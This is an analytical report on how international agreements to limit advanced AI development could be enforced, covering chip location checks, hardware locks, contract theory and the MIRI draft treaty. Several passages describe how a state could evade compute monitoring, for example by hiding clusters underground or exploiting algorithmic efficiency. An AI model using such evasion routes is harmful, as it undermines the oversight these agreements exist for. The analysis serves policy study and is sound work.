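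Nvidia's recent conduct supports Foster. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays. That is a substantial test of the basic method, though it doesn't show that the method would catch a determined smuggler.

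The most careful assessment of that question is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that the United States could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends a central system that sends signals to the chips. A certified third party would run the servers, and physical inspections would follow up suspicious results. But it also finds significant shortcomings, which it argues the debate has neglected. On this view, location checks help officials decide where to look, but people still have to confirm a breach and punish it.

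By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China protested, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. His was the last approval they needed to go into the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it.

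If the Act becomes law, it will verify where chips are, but it will not disable them for breaking a treaty. It is an American export rule that doesn't implement a treaty or limit what anyone may compute. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the draft bill avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

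Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which would make it a hardware lock. But the lock would rest on American law alone, so it would give other countries no assurance about what the United States did with its own chips.

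## What happens when events do not fit the programmed rule?

Suppose the chips in North's data centres block any training run above 10²⁵ operations unless East approves it. A new disease breaks out, and North's scientists want to train a larger model to help design a vaccine. East would probably agree, but hackers have disabled the system its government uses to sign approvals, so the chips block the run. The negotiators would have made an exception if they had thought of this case, and an official enforcing the treaty might have made one on the spot.

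Even detailed agreements leave gaps. The Algiers Accords contained pages of banking detail but had no rule for the surplus in one of their accounts. The economic theory of incomplete contracts addresses such gaps, and it is directly relevant to deciding how much of an agreement to automate.

### Who decides what the contract left out

Economic theory long assumed that the parties to a contract wrote down everything that could happen. Hart (2017) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that he and Sanford Grossman gave up this assumption in the summer of 1983. Real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, so Hart and Grossman asked who has the right to decide about whatever is missing. They called this the residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means holding this right over it.

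Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built on Williamson's work and gave the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book. If the contract does not mention a second print run and one turns out to be profitable, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. The publisher can offer to pay for it, but a printer who owns the press can hold out for a large share of the profit.

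Parties leave gaps in contracts because it is too difficult to describe every possible situation in advance, although they can often agree easily on what to do once a situation has arisen. Hart gives the example of a power station that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract with it. The station needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce and more expensive to burn, and it can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the station has no other mine nearby.

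In what economists call hold-up, one side reopens the terms after the other has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. A power station that foresees hold-up may locate midway between several mines, even if this raises its transport costs. It could also buy a mine and order the manager to dig cleaner coal, but the manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner could take the gains. Giving one party the residual right to decide what the contract leaves open takes that right from the other, so both have reason to bargain hard over it.

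Under an ordinary treaty, each government keeps the right to decide what happens on its own territory when the treaty does not clearly cover a case. It can leave a machine running while diplomats argue about whether the treaty applies. A hardware lock transfers that right to whoever can sign new rules for the chip. If nobody can, the original programmers have in effect settled every future case, including those they never considered.

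Some gaps remain even when the parties foresee the problem, because they can't prove the relevant facts to anyone else. A fact is observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) illustrates the difference with an American case about salmon fishing. The Alaska Packers Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents a fish, and took them by ship to Alaska. There they refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed.

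A trial court enforced the higher wage in 1901, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 1902. The fishermen may have been exploiting a company that could no longer replace them, or the job may have turned out to be worse than they expected. Later research found evidence for both views. The fishermen may honestly have believed that the company's nets were no good, but the catch that season was exceptionally large, and they had met other fishermen who earned twice as much.

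A program would have even less information than those two courts, since it can't question witnesses. North and East might both know that a faulty sensor had tripped a lock, but a program that relies only on that sensor would still impose the penalty.

Theorists have designed ways to make parties reveal what they both know. In a simple one, each party separately reports the fact, and if the reports differ, both pay a large fine to an outsider. Each party then does best by matching the report it expects from the other, even if that report is a lie. More elaborate versions remove this problem but can fail if the parties honestly disagree even slightly about the facts, as Holden and Malani explain. Hart knew of no real contract that used such a scheme. Rival states are unlikely to make one work, since they often disagree a great deal about the facts.

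### What vague terms save

*Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (Sklaroff, 2017) argues that the imprecision of ordinary contracts saves money. A company that hires a sales agent can require "commercially reasonable efforts" without listing everything the agent must do. If they later disagree, a court can work out what the phrase meant in that trade and that year. A program needs conditions that a computer can evaluate, so the company and the agent would have to list every duty beforehand, when they know least about what the job will involve.

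Parties also save money by not enforcing what they wrote. In one of Sklaroff's examples, a supplier delivers poor goods and wants to make amends by letting the customer pay 60 days late. With a paper contract, the two can agree to this in a conversation. A smart contract would collect the payment on the original date unless they had written the extension into it as an option. To do that, they would have had to negotiate at the outset about a bad delivery that might never happen, and about what to do if there was another.

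Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, criticised smart contracts for resting on a narrow view of what law does. According to AcaWiki's summary, people sometimes include terms in contracts that they know no court would enforce, because the terms set expectations for how everyone should behave.

Even blockchain companies have used conventional contracts when the future was uncertain. Ripple, which runs a payment network, hired the software consortium R3 to help develop its business. In return, R3 received an option to buy 5 billion units of Ripple's currency, XRP, for $0.0085 each. By September 2017 the price had risen to about $0.20, which made the option worth roughly $960 million, and the two were suing each other. Ripple accused R3 of failing to negotiate a longer partnership in good faith, and R3 replied that Ripple had no right to cancel the option. A smart contract would have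 let R3 take the coins at once. Sklaroff finds it almost unthinkable that Ripple would have signed one, because nobody could have translated "good faith" into code.

Electronic data interchange, an older technology, suggests a workable compromise. From the 1970s, it let companies' computers exchange orders and invoices. Its promoters expected it to replace paper contracts, but it never did. Sklaroff attributes its success to not replacing them, since computers handled the routine messages while managers could still change terms and make concessions to keep a customer.

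Governments also make concessions, but they can't bargain with a penalty that nobody can waive. Britain, France and Germany could offer Iran a postponement of snapback only because they could decide whether to start the process.

### Why a party might want its hands tied

The freedom to change terms, which Sklaroff values, also makes hold-up possible. Holden and Malani illustrate the problem with invented figures for a deal in which Corning makes glass for Apple's phones. Each company can invest $5. Apple's investment raises the value of the glass from $32 to $40, and Corning's cuts the cost of making it from $16 to $10. If both invest, their combined gain is 40 − 10 − 5 − 5, or $20.

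If the companies will renegotiate the price afterwards and split any extra gain equally, Corning would spend $5 to save $6 but keep only $3 of the saving. Apple would spend $5 to add $8 in value and keep only $4. So neither invests, and the combined gain falls to $32 − $16 = $16.

The companies can recover the missing $4 by fixing the way they will renegotiate:

1. Corning gets the right to insist on a default trade, in which it supplies five-sixths of the order for $23.33.
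2. Apple gets to make one offer, which Corning must either accept or reject in favour of the default.

Under the default, Corning ends with 23.33 − (5/6 × 10) − 5 = $10 if it invests and 23.33 − (5/6 × 16) = $10 if it does not. It is therefore willing to invest, and slightly better terms would make it prefer investing. Apple only has to offer Corning as much as the default would give it. Apple keeps the whole $8 from its own investment, so it invests too.

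This works only if Apple can't make a second offer. A penalty clause could deter it, but courts dislike penalties that exceed the actual loss. And if the penalty were due to an outsider, both companies would rather share the money than hand it over. Holden and Malani imagine a machine that burns the cash inside it if a party breaks the agreement, or if anyone, even a judge, tries to switch it off. They argue that a smart contract could have the same effect by sending the penalty irreversibly to strangers.

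The companies could still undo the arrangement with a side deal. To prevent that, the program would need access to their messages and other accounts. A company might conceivably agree to this, but it is hard to imagine a government doing so.

Rigid terms may also prevent resentment. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that people judge what they are owed by what the contract allows. A flexible contract allows many outcomes, so a party can more easily feel short-changed and respond by doing a worse job, which Hart and Moore call shading. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) tested the idea in an experiment and found much less shading under rigid contracts. This trading experiment is only weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that discretion has a drawback even when nobody abuses it.

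Hold-up is a serious danger in disarmament. Suppose North scraps half its AI chips in return for East's promise to stay below a limit on training. Once the chips are gone, East can demand a higher limit for itself, because North would need years to rebuild. If North expects this, it won't scrap the chips. A rule that East can't reopen protects North and makes the deal possible.

The two sides of this debate disagree less than they seem to. Holden and Malani recommend locking in the original terms only if the expected cost of hold-up exceeds the expected cost of inflexibility, and Sklaroff thinks the cost of inflexibility is greatest when the future is uncertain. A lock therefore suits the same quick, easily checked exchanges as escrow, especially if one side has to take an irreversible step first. It is much less suited to a ten-year limit on AI training, because the technology changes quickly.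 Negotiators could still lock the treaty terms that cover an irreversible step, such as scrapping chips, and leave the rest open to revision.

### A rule that misfires one year in twenty

Holden and Malani consider a seller who must deliver a part on Friday for $100 or pay $150 in damages. On Tuesday a hurricane destroys the factory. A court might excuse the seller, but a program with no exception for disasters would collect the $150. Holden and Malani count this as an advantage, because the parties know the result in advance and can reflect it in the price. The parties can also run the program under many simulated conditions before they sign. This works well for events that are easy to foresee, such as hurricanes, but a simulation includes only the events that somebody thought of.

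Suppose a breach would cost its victim $1 billion. If a panel of people can waive the penalty, the chance of a breach in any year is 6%, because a cheater can hope to persuade the panel. If a program imposes the penalty automatically, the chance is 2%. The automatic penalty therefore reduces expected losses from breaches by 4% of $1 billion, or $40 million a year. But in 5% of years, the program punishes a state that has kept the agreement. For simplicity, assume that the panel never makes this mistake.

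If each misfire costs $500 million, misfires cost $25 million a year on average, and the automatic rule is better by $15 million. In general, the automatic rule is the better choice when

**(b₁ − b₂)H > mL**

Here b₁ is the yearly chance of a breach with a panel, b₂ is the chance with an automatic rule, H is the harm from a breach, m is the yearly chance of a misfire and L is the loss from each misfire. With these figures, discretion is the better choice when a misfire costs more than $800 million ($40 million divided by 0.05).

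The break-even point depends heavily on how firm the panel is:

| Yearly chance of a breach with a panel | Yearly gain in deterrence from automation | Loss per misfire above which the panel is better |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $40 million | $800 million |
| 4% | $20 million | $400 million |
| 3% | $10 million | $200 million |

If a misfire costs $500 million, automation is better than a weak panel but worse than one that is reasonably likely to act. States that could agree on such a panel would have little to gain from automation.

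An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose 49 misfires in 50 only pause some computers, at a cost of $100 million each, but the fiftieth destroys chips worth $50 billion. The average loss is then about $1.1 billion, which makes the panel the better choice in every row of the table.

The 5% is the hardest figure to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but many misfires would come from unforeseen events, and no test can show how common those will be. The rule may also miss breaches that its drafters failed to describe, and a determined state would look for such breaches. The 2% has to include them, so it may be too low.

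### Repairs and what they give up

*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) distinguishes strong smart contracts from weak ones by how hard they are to revoke or change. Any mechanism that lets people correct a wrong result makes a contract weaker in this sense, and a state that deserves its penalty will try to use the same mechanism to escape it.

A review date lets the parties replace a rule that has gone out of date, as a fixed limit on computation probably would. It also creates a scheduled opportunity for hold-up. If the old rule continues when talks fail, the state that benefits from it can refuse any change or demand large concessions in return. If the rule lapses instead, a state that wants to escape it only has to wait. Frequent reviews keep the rule current, but they make each side less willing to scrap anything in reliance on it.

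The parties can vote to amend a rule whenever something unexpected happens. Between two states, both must consent, so if the rule misfires, the injured state may have to offer the other something in return for its vote. A larger group can decide by majority. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. This has kept the treaty up to date, but the new limits bind even the states that voted against them. A majority with the power to correct an unfair penalty could also use it to cancel a fair one, as the vote to reverse The DAO's losses suggested. Whoever signs the updates for AI chips would have the same power.

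An arbitrator could rule within hours on North's request to train the vaccine model. But the arbitrator might hesitate, or give in to threats or bribes, and the salmon case shows that honest judges can disagree. The parties could reduce these risks by letting the arbitrator decide only whether a sensor had failed. The arbitrator then couldn't approve the vaccine training, because no sensor had failed.

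A delay before the penalty gives people time to spot a mistake, but it also gives a cheater time to finish. Snapback allowed 30 days. In that time, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform another 10²⁵ operations, enough for a second full training run. A better design would pause the run at once and wait before doing anything permanent, such as blowing the chips' fuses. Even a pause would disrupt hospitals that rely on the same machines, and a rival could trigger false alarms to slow a competitor.

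Finally, the parties can replace a single trigger with several thresholds, each with a stronger response. The chips might alert East at 8 × 10²⁴ operations, slow the run down at 10²⁵ and stop it at 1.2 × 10²⁵. A small counting error would then do little harm. But a laboratory that could tolerate slower training would treat 1.2 × 10²⁵ as the real limit.

Investors in start-ups use a more promising version. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that an investor may gain control of the board if a company's earnings fall below a set level, while the founders keep or regain control if the company does well. The measurement determines who decides, and those people then choose what to do. Similarly, control of a training run that reached 8 × 10²⁴ operations could pass from the laboratory to a joint panel, and the run would stop at 10²⁵ unless the panel let it continue.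 The panel could approve the vaccine model. If the panel deadlocked, the run would stop, which would block a cheater but could also block a vaccine.

No combination of these repairs removes the dilemma. People who can change the rule to rescue a vaccine project can also change it for a state that invents an emergency or pressures the panel. But if nobody can change it, a rule that wrongly triggers in 5% of years has a 40% chance of punishing an innocent state at least once in ten years, and a 92% chance in fifty. Rigid rules are therefore much easier to justify when the penalty is a pause that people can later lift than when it destroys the machines.

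## Which resources can be locked, and which cannot?

Escrow works only for assets that an agent can hold, and hardware locks work only on machines that can be switched off. North could deposit money in a foreign bank or allow East's lock in its data centres, but it cannot deposit or lock what its researchers know about training AI models. This is a serious gap in any agreement on advanced AI, because chips are the main thing such an agreement can lock, and better training methods let a developer reach the same result with fewer of them.

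### Five tests

Suppose East wants security for a promise that North has made. A resource makes good security if:

1. East can count it, and so knows whether North has handed over or declared all of it.
2. North can't copy it, since a copy kept at home would make the deposit worthless.
3. North would need a long time to replace it.
4. It depends on something outside North's control, such as a foreign bank's ledger or a supplier's signature.
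5. North can't easily take it back by force.

| | Countable | Hard to copy | Slow to replace | Depends on outsiders | Hard to retake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a foreign bank | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lockable |
| AI chips | If inspectors can find them | Yes | Yes, for now | For supply and signed updates | Only if kept abroad | Lockable for a time |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if imported | No | Useful mainly as an off-switch |
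| Model weights | No | No | No, if a copy survives | No | No | Lockable only while secret |
| Algorithms | No | No | No | No | No | Not lockable |
| Trained people | Roughly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Governments can watch them, not lock them |
| Armed force | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | States can limit or scrap it, not lock it |

Energy is easy to meter, and a large power station takes years to build. But most big states produce much of their own electricity, and a national cut-off would cut power to hospitals as well as data centres. Locking the energy supply works better at a single site, where an inspector can cut it off for one building.

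A model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, are easy to copy. A trillion of them take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A company can guard weights it has never released, but it can't recall published ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, many of them openly released. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore leaves people free to use those models and limits only how much further training anyone may give them.

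Algorithms fail every test for a resource that can be locked. An improvement in training may be a page of mathematics, and nobody can make a researcher forget it. Researchers are scarce and slow to train, but a modern government could hardly send them abroad as hostages, the way Britain sent two peers to Paris in 1748.

States have counted and scrapped weapons under treaties for a century. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Putting an army in escrow is different, because anyone who could hold North's army and refuse to return it would be strong enough to rule North, which again raises the prospect of Bostrom's singleton. A government that used AI agents instead of soldiers might build them to refuse orders that break a treaty, but that would restrict only the agents' conduct and leave the weapons in the government's possession.

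### Russia's reserves

Locking a resource can fail to change what its owner does, even when the resource passes nearly every test. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Most of the money was in securities at Euroclear, a depository in Belgium. The frozen reserves existed as entries in Western institutions' books, so Russia had no practical way to seize them. Russia could still use the gold in its own vaults and its Chinese currency.

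The war went on for years. The frozen money was a poor deterrent partly because Russia had never posted it as a bond. No agreement specified a sum that Russia would lose if it invaded, and Russia presumably didn't expect to lose this money, or it would have moved more of it beforehand. After the freeze, the money could influence Russia only through the hope of getting it back, and that hope weakened as Western governments discussed spending it on Ukraine.

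High oil and gas prices also gave Russia a current-account surplus of more than $220 billion in 2022, equal to over two-thirds of what it had lost. Money is therefore only moderately slow for an energy exporter to replace.

Until December 2025, the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so a single member government could have ended it. The EU then changed the default so that the money stays frozen indefinitely. A treaty bond could avoid some of these weaknesses by stating the condition and the sum in advance.

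### The chips that nobody can find

Locking chips is more promising, because an AI project can't overcome a shortage of them as quickly by spending money, but it only works on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, starts from the principle that any collection of chips big enough to break an agreement must be under control. It divides the task into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden.

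If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a monitored facility are doing, they can shut off its power as a crude fallback. For new chips, governments could halt production at the few factories that make them. The rest of the supply chain is just as narrow. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Hidden chips have no such fallback, because inspectors can't cut the power to a building they haven't found. These buildings also get harder to find as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

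Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity. These buildings are recognisable by their cooling equipment. They need cooling towers or large water chillers for a floor area of only about 2,000 square metres, and just 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a supermarket or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

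The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes largely from one open-source program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners of the four missed data centres presumably weren't trying to hide them. A state that was trying could, for instance, build underground and generate its own electricity so that nothing showed up in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

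Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace most of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be 10,000 chips, enough for the month-long training run in the earlier example.

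Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large buildings. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would need to locate a much larger share, but perhaps only once. If they could track every new chip from the factory, they would have to find the hidden stock only when the agreement began, and those chips would gradually wear out and become obsolete.

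### How knowledge shrinks the target

The number of chips needed for a violation falls as researchers find better ways to train models, but that reassuring argument assumes it stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the number falls.

They first combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had used the same training recipe at several sizes, so differences in the score mostly reflected differences in compute. On average, the score rose by 0.168 each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Among the best models, the score that a developer could reach with a fixed amount of compute was rising by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would have required

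**e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6**

times as much. Put the other way round, the compute needed for a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train when North and East sign their agreement, an equally capable one takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need, assuming as before that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

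| Years after signing | Operations needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 days | 13 days | 134 days |

At the start, a cheater needs a facility that satellites can probably see. Two years later, 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building can do the same work in under three months. A year after that, the chips needed would fit in a shipping container.

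The same reasoning gives a rough lifespan for any limit on compute. If C₀ is the limit, C₁ is the largest run that a hidden cluster could complete, and r is the yearly gain in efficiency, the limit lasts

**T = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln r**

years before a hidden cluster can match what it forbids. A cluster of 1,000 chips that stays hidden for 100 days can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Against a limit of 10²⁶, that gives just under two years at a sixfold gain, and about three at the threefold gain that earlier research had found. Better hardware shortens the time further. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year.

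The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama generation they used, Ho and colleagues got anything from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. They also had to assume that the rate is the same for small training runs as for large ones, which is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs far more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. In one estimate from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), most of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that depend on scale, and only about 2.6-fold from changes that don't. If small runs do benefit less, a cheat with a small cluster would gain less than the table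 shows, and the table's bottom row is the least reliable.

Evidence from the companies still points to fast erosion. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had trained most of those it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. But he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a lock on chips would slow a developer even if a limit on single training runs didn't.

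The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. That is fair, but a limit of 10²⁶ would still have missed several of the year's leading models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion for regulation, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for California's AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵. At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

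A limit on what a model can do would not go out of date in this way. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A more efficient method reaches a given loss with less compute, but the loss limit stays the same. But this measure doesn't cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Each company would also make its own commitment under Pachocki's proposal, and a rival state would want to check the measurements.

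### Banning research

The MIRI draft tries to deal with this erosion directly. It would set up a coalition led by the United States and China and forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, had used, which left some margin for progress. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²². Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that inspectors could visit.

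Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that many would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even on fairly optimistic assumptions about speed. But after one year of sixfold progress, the same 16 chips could train a model that matches the forbidden one in four months. Scher and colleagues used the older threefold estimate and still thought a verification system would survive only a few years unless it became draconian, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. They also worried about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold gain by itself, by one estimate. A completely different approach to AI might need hardly any specialised chips.

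Ideas cannot be locked, so the draft relies on national law to restrict research. Governments would ban or closely supervise work on more efficient training, training spread across scattered computers, better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. Applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. An agency in each country would explain the rules to researchers and punish those who broke them. As a precedent for severe penalties, the commentary cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death sentence for some treasonous disclosures of nuclear secrets.

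American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. There is a precedent for paying such people. From 1994 an international centre employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills. The draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

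One provision uses the chips to detect forbidden research. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code. If they found a new and better method, they would know somebody had broken the ban. A secret programme could avoid detection this way by never using its discoveries at a monitored facility.

The ban would be weakest against a government that broke it deliberately, because the agency meant to punish the researchers would belong to the state that employed them. Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative kind of AI might take only a few people with ordinary computers, and intelligence agencies could easily miss it.

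AI systems that do research create a newer problem. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, so their draft lets people keep running existing models. By November 2026 Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). AP based its story on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is even roughly right, a permitted model on permitted chips could do some of the forbidden research, and interviews with human researchers wouldn't reveal it. According to the draft's commentary, inspectors would find it much harder to tell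 what an existing model is being used for than to detect the training of a new one.

### Sanctions and force

The draft would let inspectors into a site in a suspected country within 24 hours, but the coalition's council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution against itself. A formal finding that a country had broken the agreement would also require consensus.

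Individual states could act without the council's approval. A state with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could impose trade sanctions, freeze assets or deny visas. If these failed, or if there was no time to try them, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. Scher and colleagues describe these measures openly because they think the threat deters better when everyone knows about it. A government would still have to decide to carry out the threat, possibly against a nuclear power and based on disputed intelligence.

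The draft comes closest to automatic enforcement in its rules for withdrawal. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its larger chip clusters and chip-making machines within that time. The commentary suggests stronger versions, such as installing American and Chinese kill switches in each other's data centres or moving important equipment to third countries that could confiscate it. The departing state would keep its researchers and their knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the whole chip industry from nothing might take a country a decade or more, but better algorithms would reduce the number of chips it had to make.

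## Can any deposit outweigh the prize for winning an AI race?

In the earlier example, a $60 million bond was enough to stop a state from cheating. A government that broke an agreement on advanced AI, however, might hope to win lasting power over every other country, which is worth far more than any ordinary deposit. If it succeeded, it might also be strong enough to take the deposit back.

### Decisive strategic advantage

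A state has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is so large that it can get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A lead in AI might produce such an advantage through new weapons, cyberattacks that disable a rival's forces, or AI systems that improve their successors too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

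Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this could happen with a lead of only months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his prediction that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two possible prizes. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most matters but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them.

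Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that anyone could win the larger prize. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the winner would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Fearon expects AI to fall short of this, providing neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence, as he argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An attacker could not test such a complicated operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads.

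The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case in an interview with the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. According to a summary by their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, even a 95% effective first strike would be a massive gamble. A strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) replies that cost, not physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side that relies on missile defence runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to take over most of the design, testing and paperwork in aerospace, which could cut the leading country's costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands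 of interceptors in orbit.

His figures don't quite support the conclusion. He imagines interceptors at $100,000 each, which would require a hundredfold price cut, since a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. He also doesn't explain how an attacker could be confident that all these systems would work together the first time. Fearon has the stronger case for now, although cheap engineering could weaken it.

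Governments will act on what they believe about the prize, whether or not they are right, as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A state may attack first if it wrongly expects its rival to disarm it, or break a treaty if it wrongly expects to win everything. A bond therefore has to outweigh the prize as the potential cheater sees it.

### Deposits against conquest

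In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, could convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. Without such assurance, a rival might start a war while it still had a chance.

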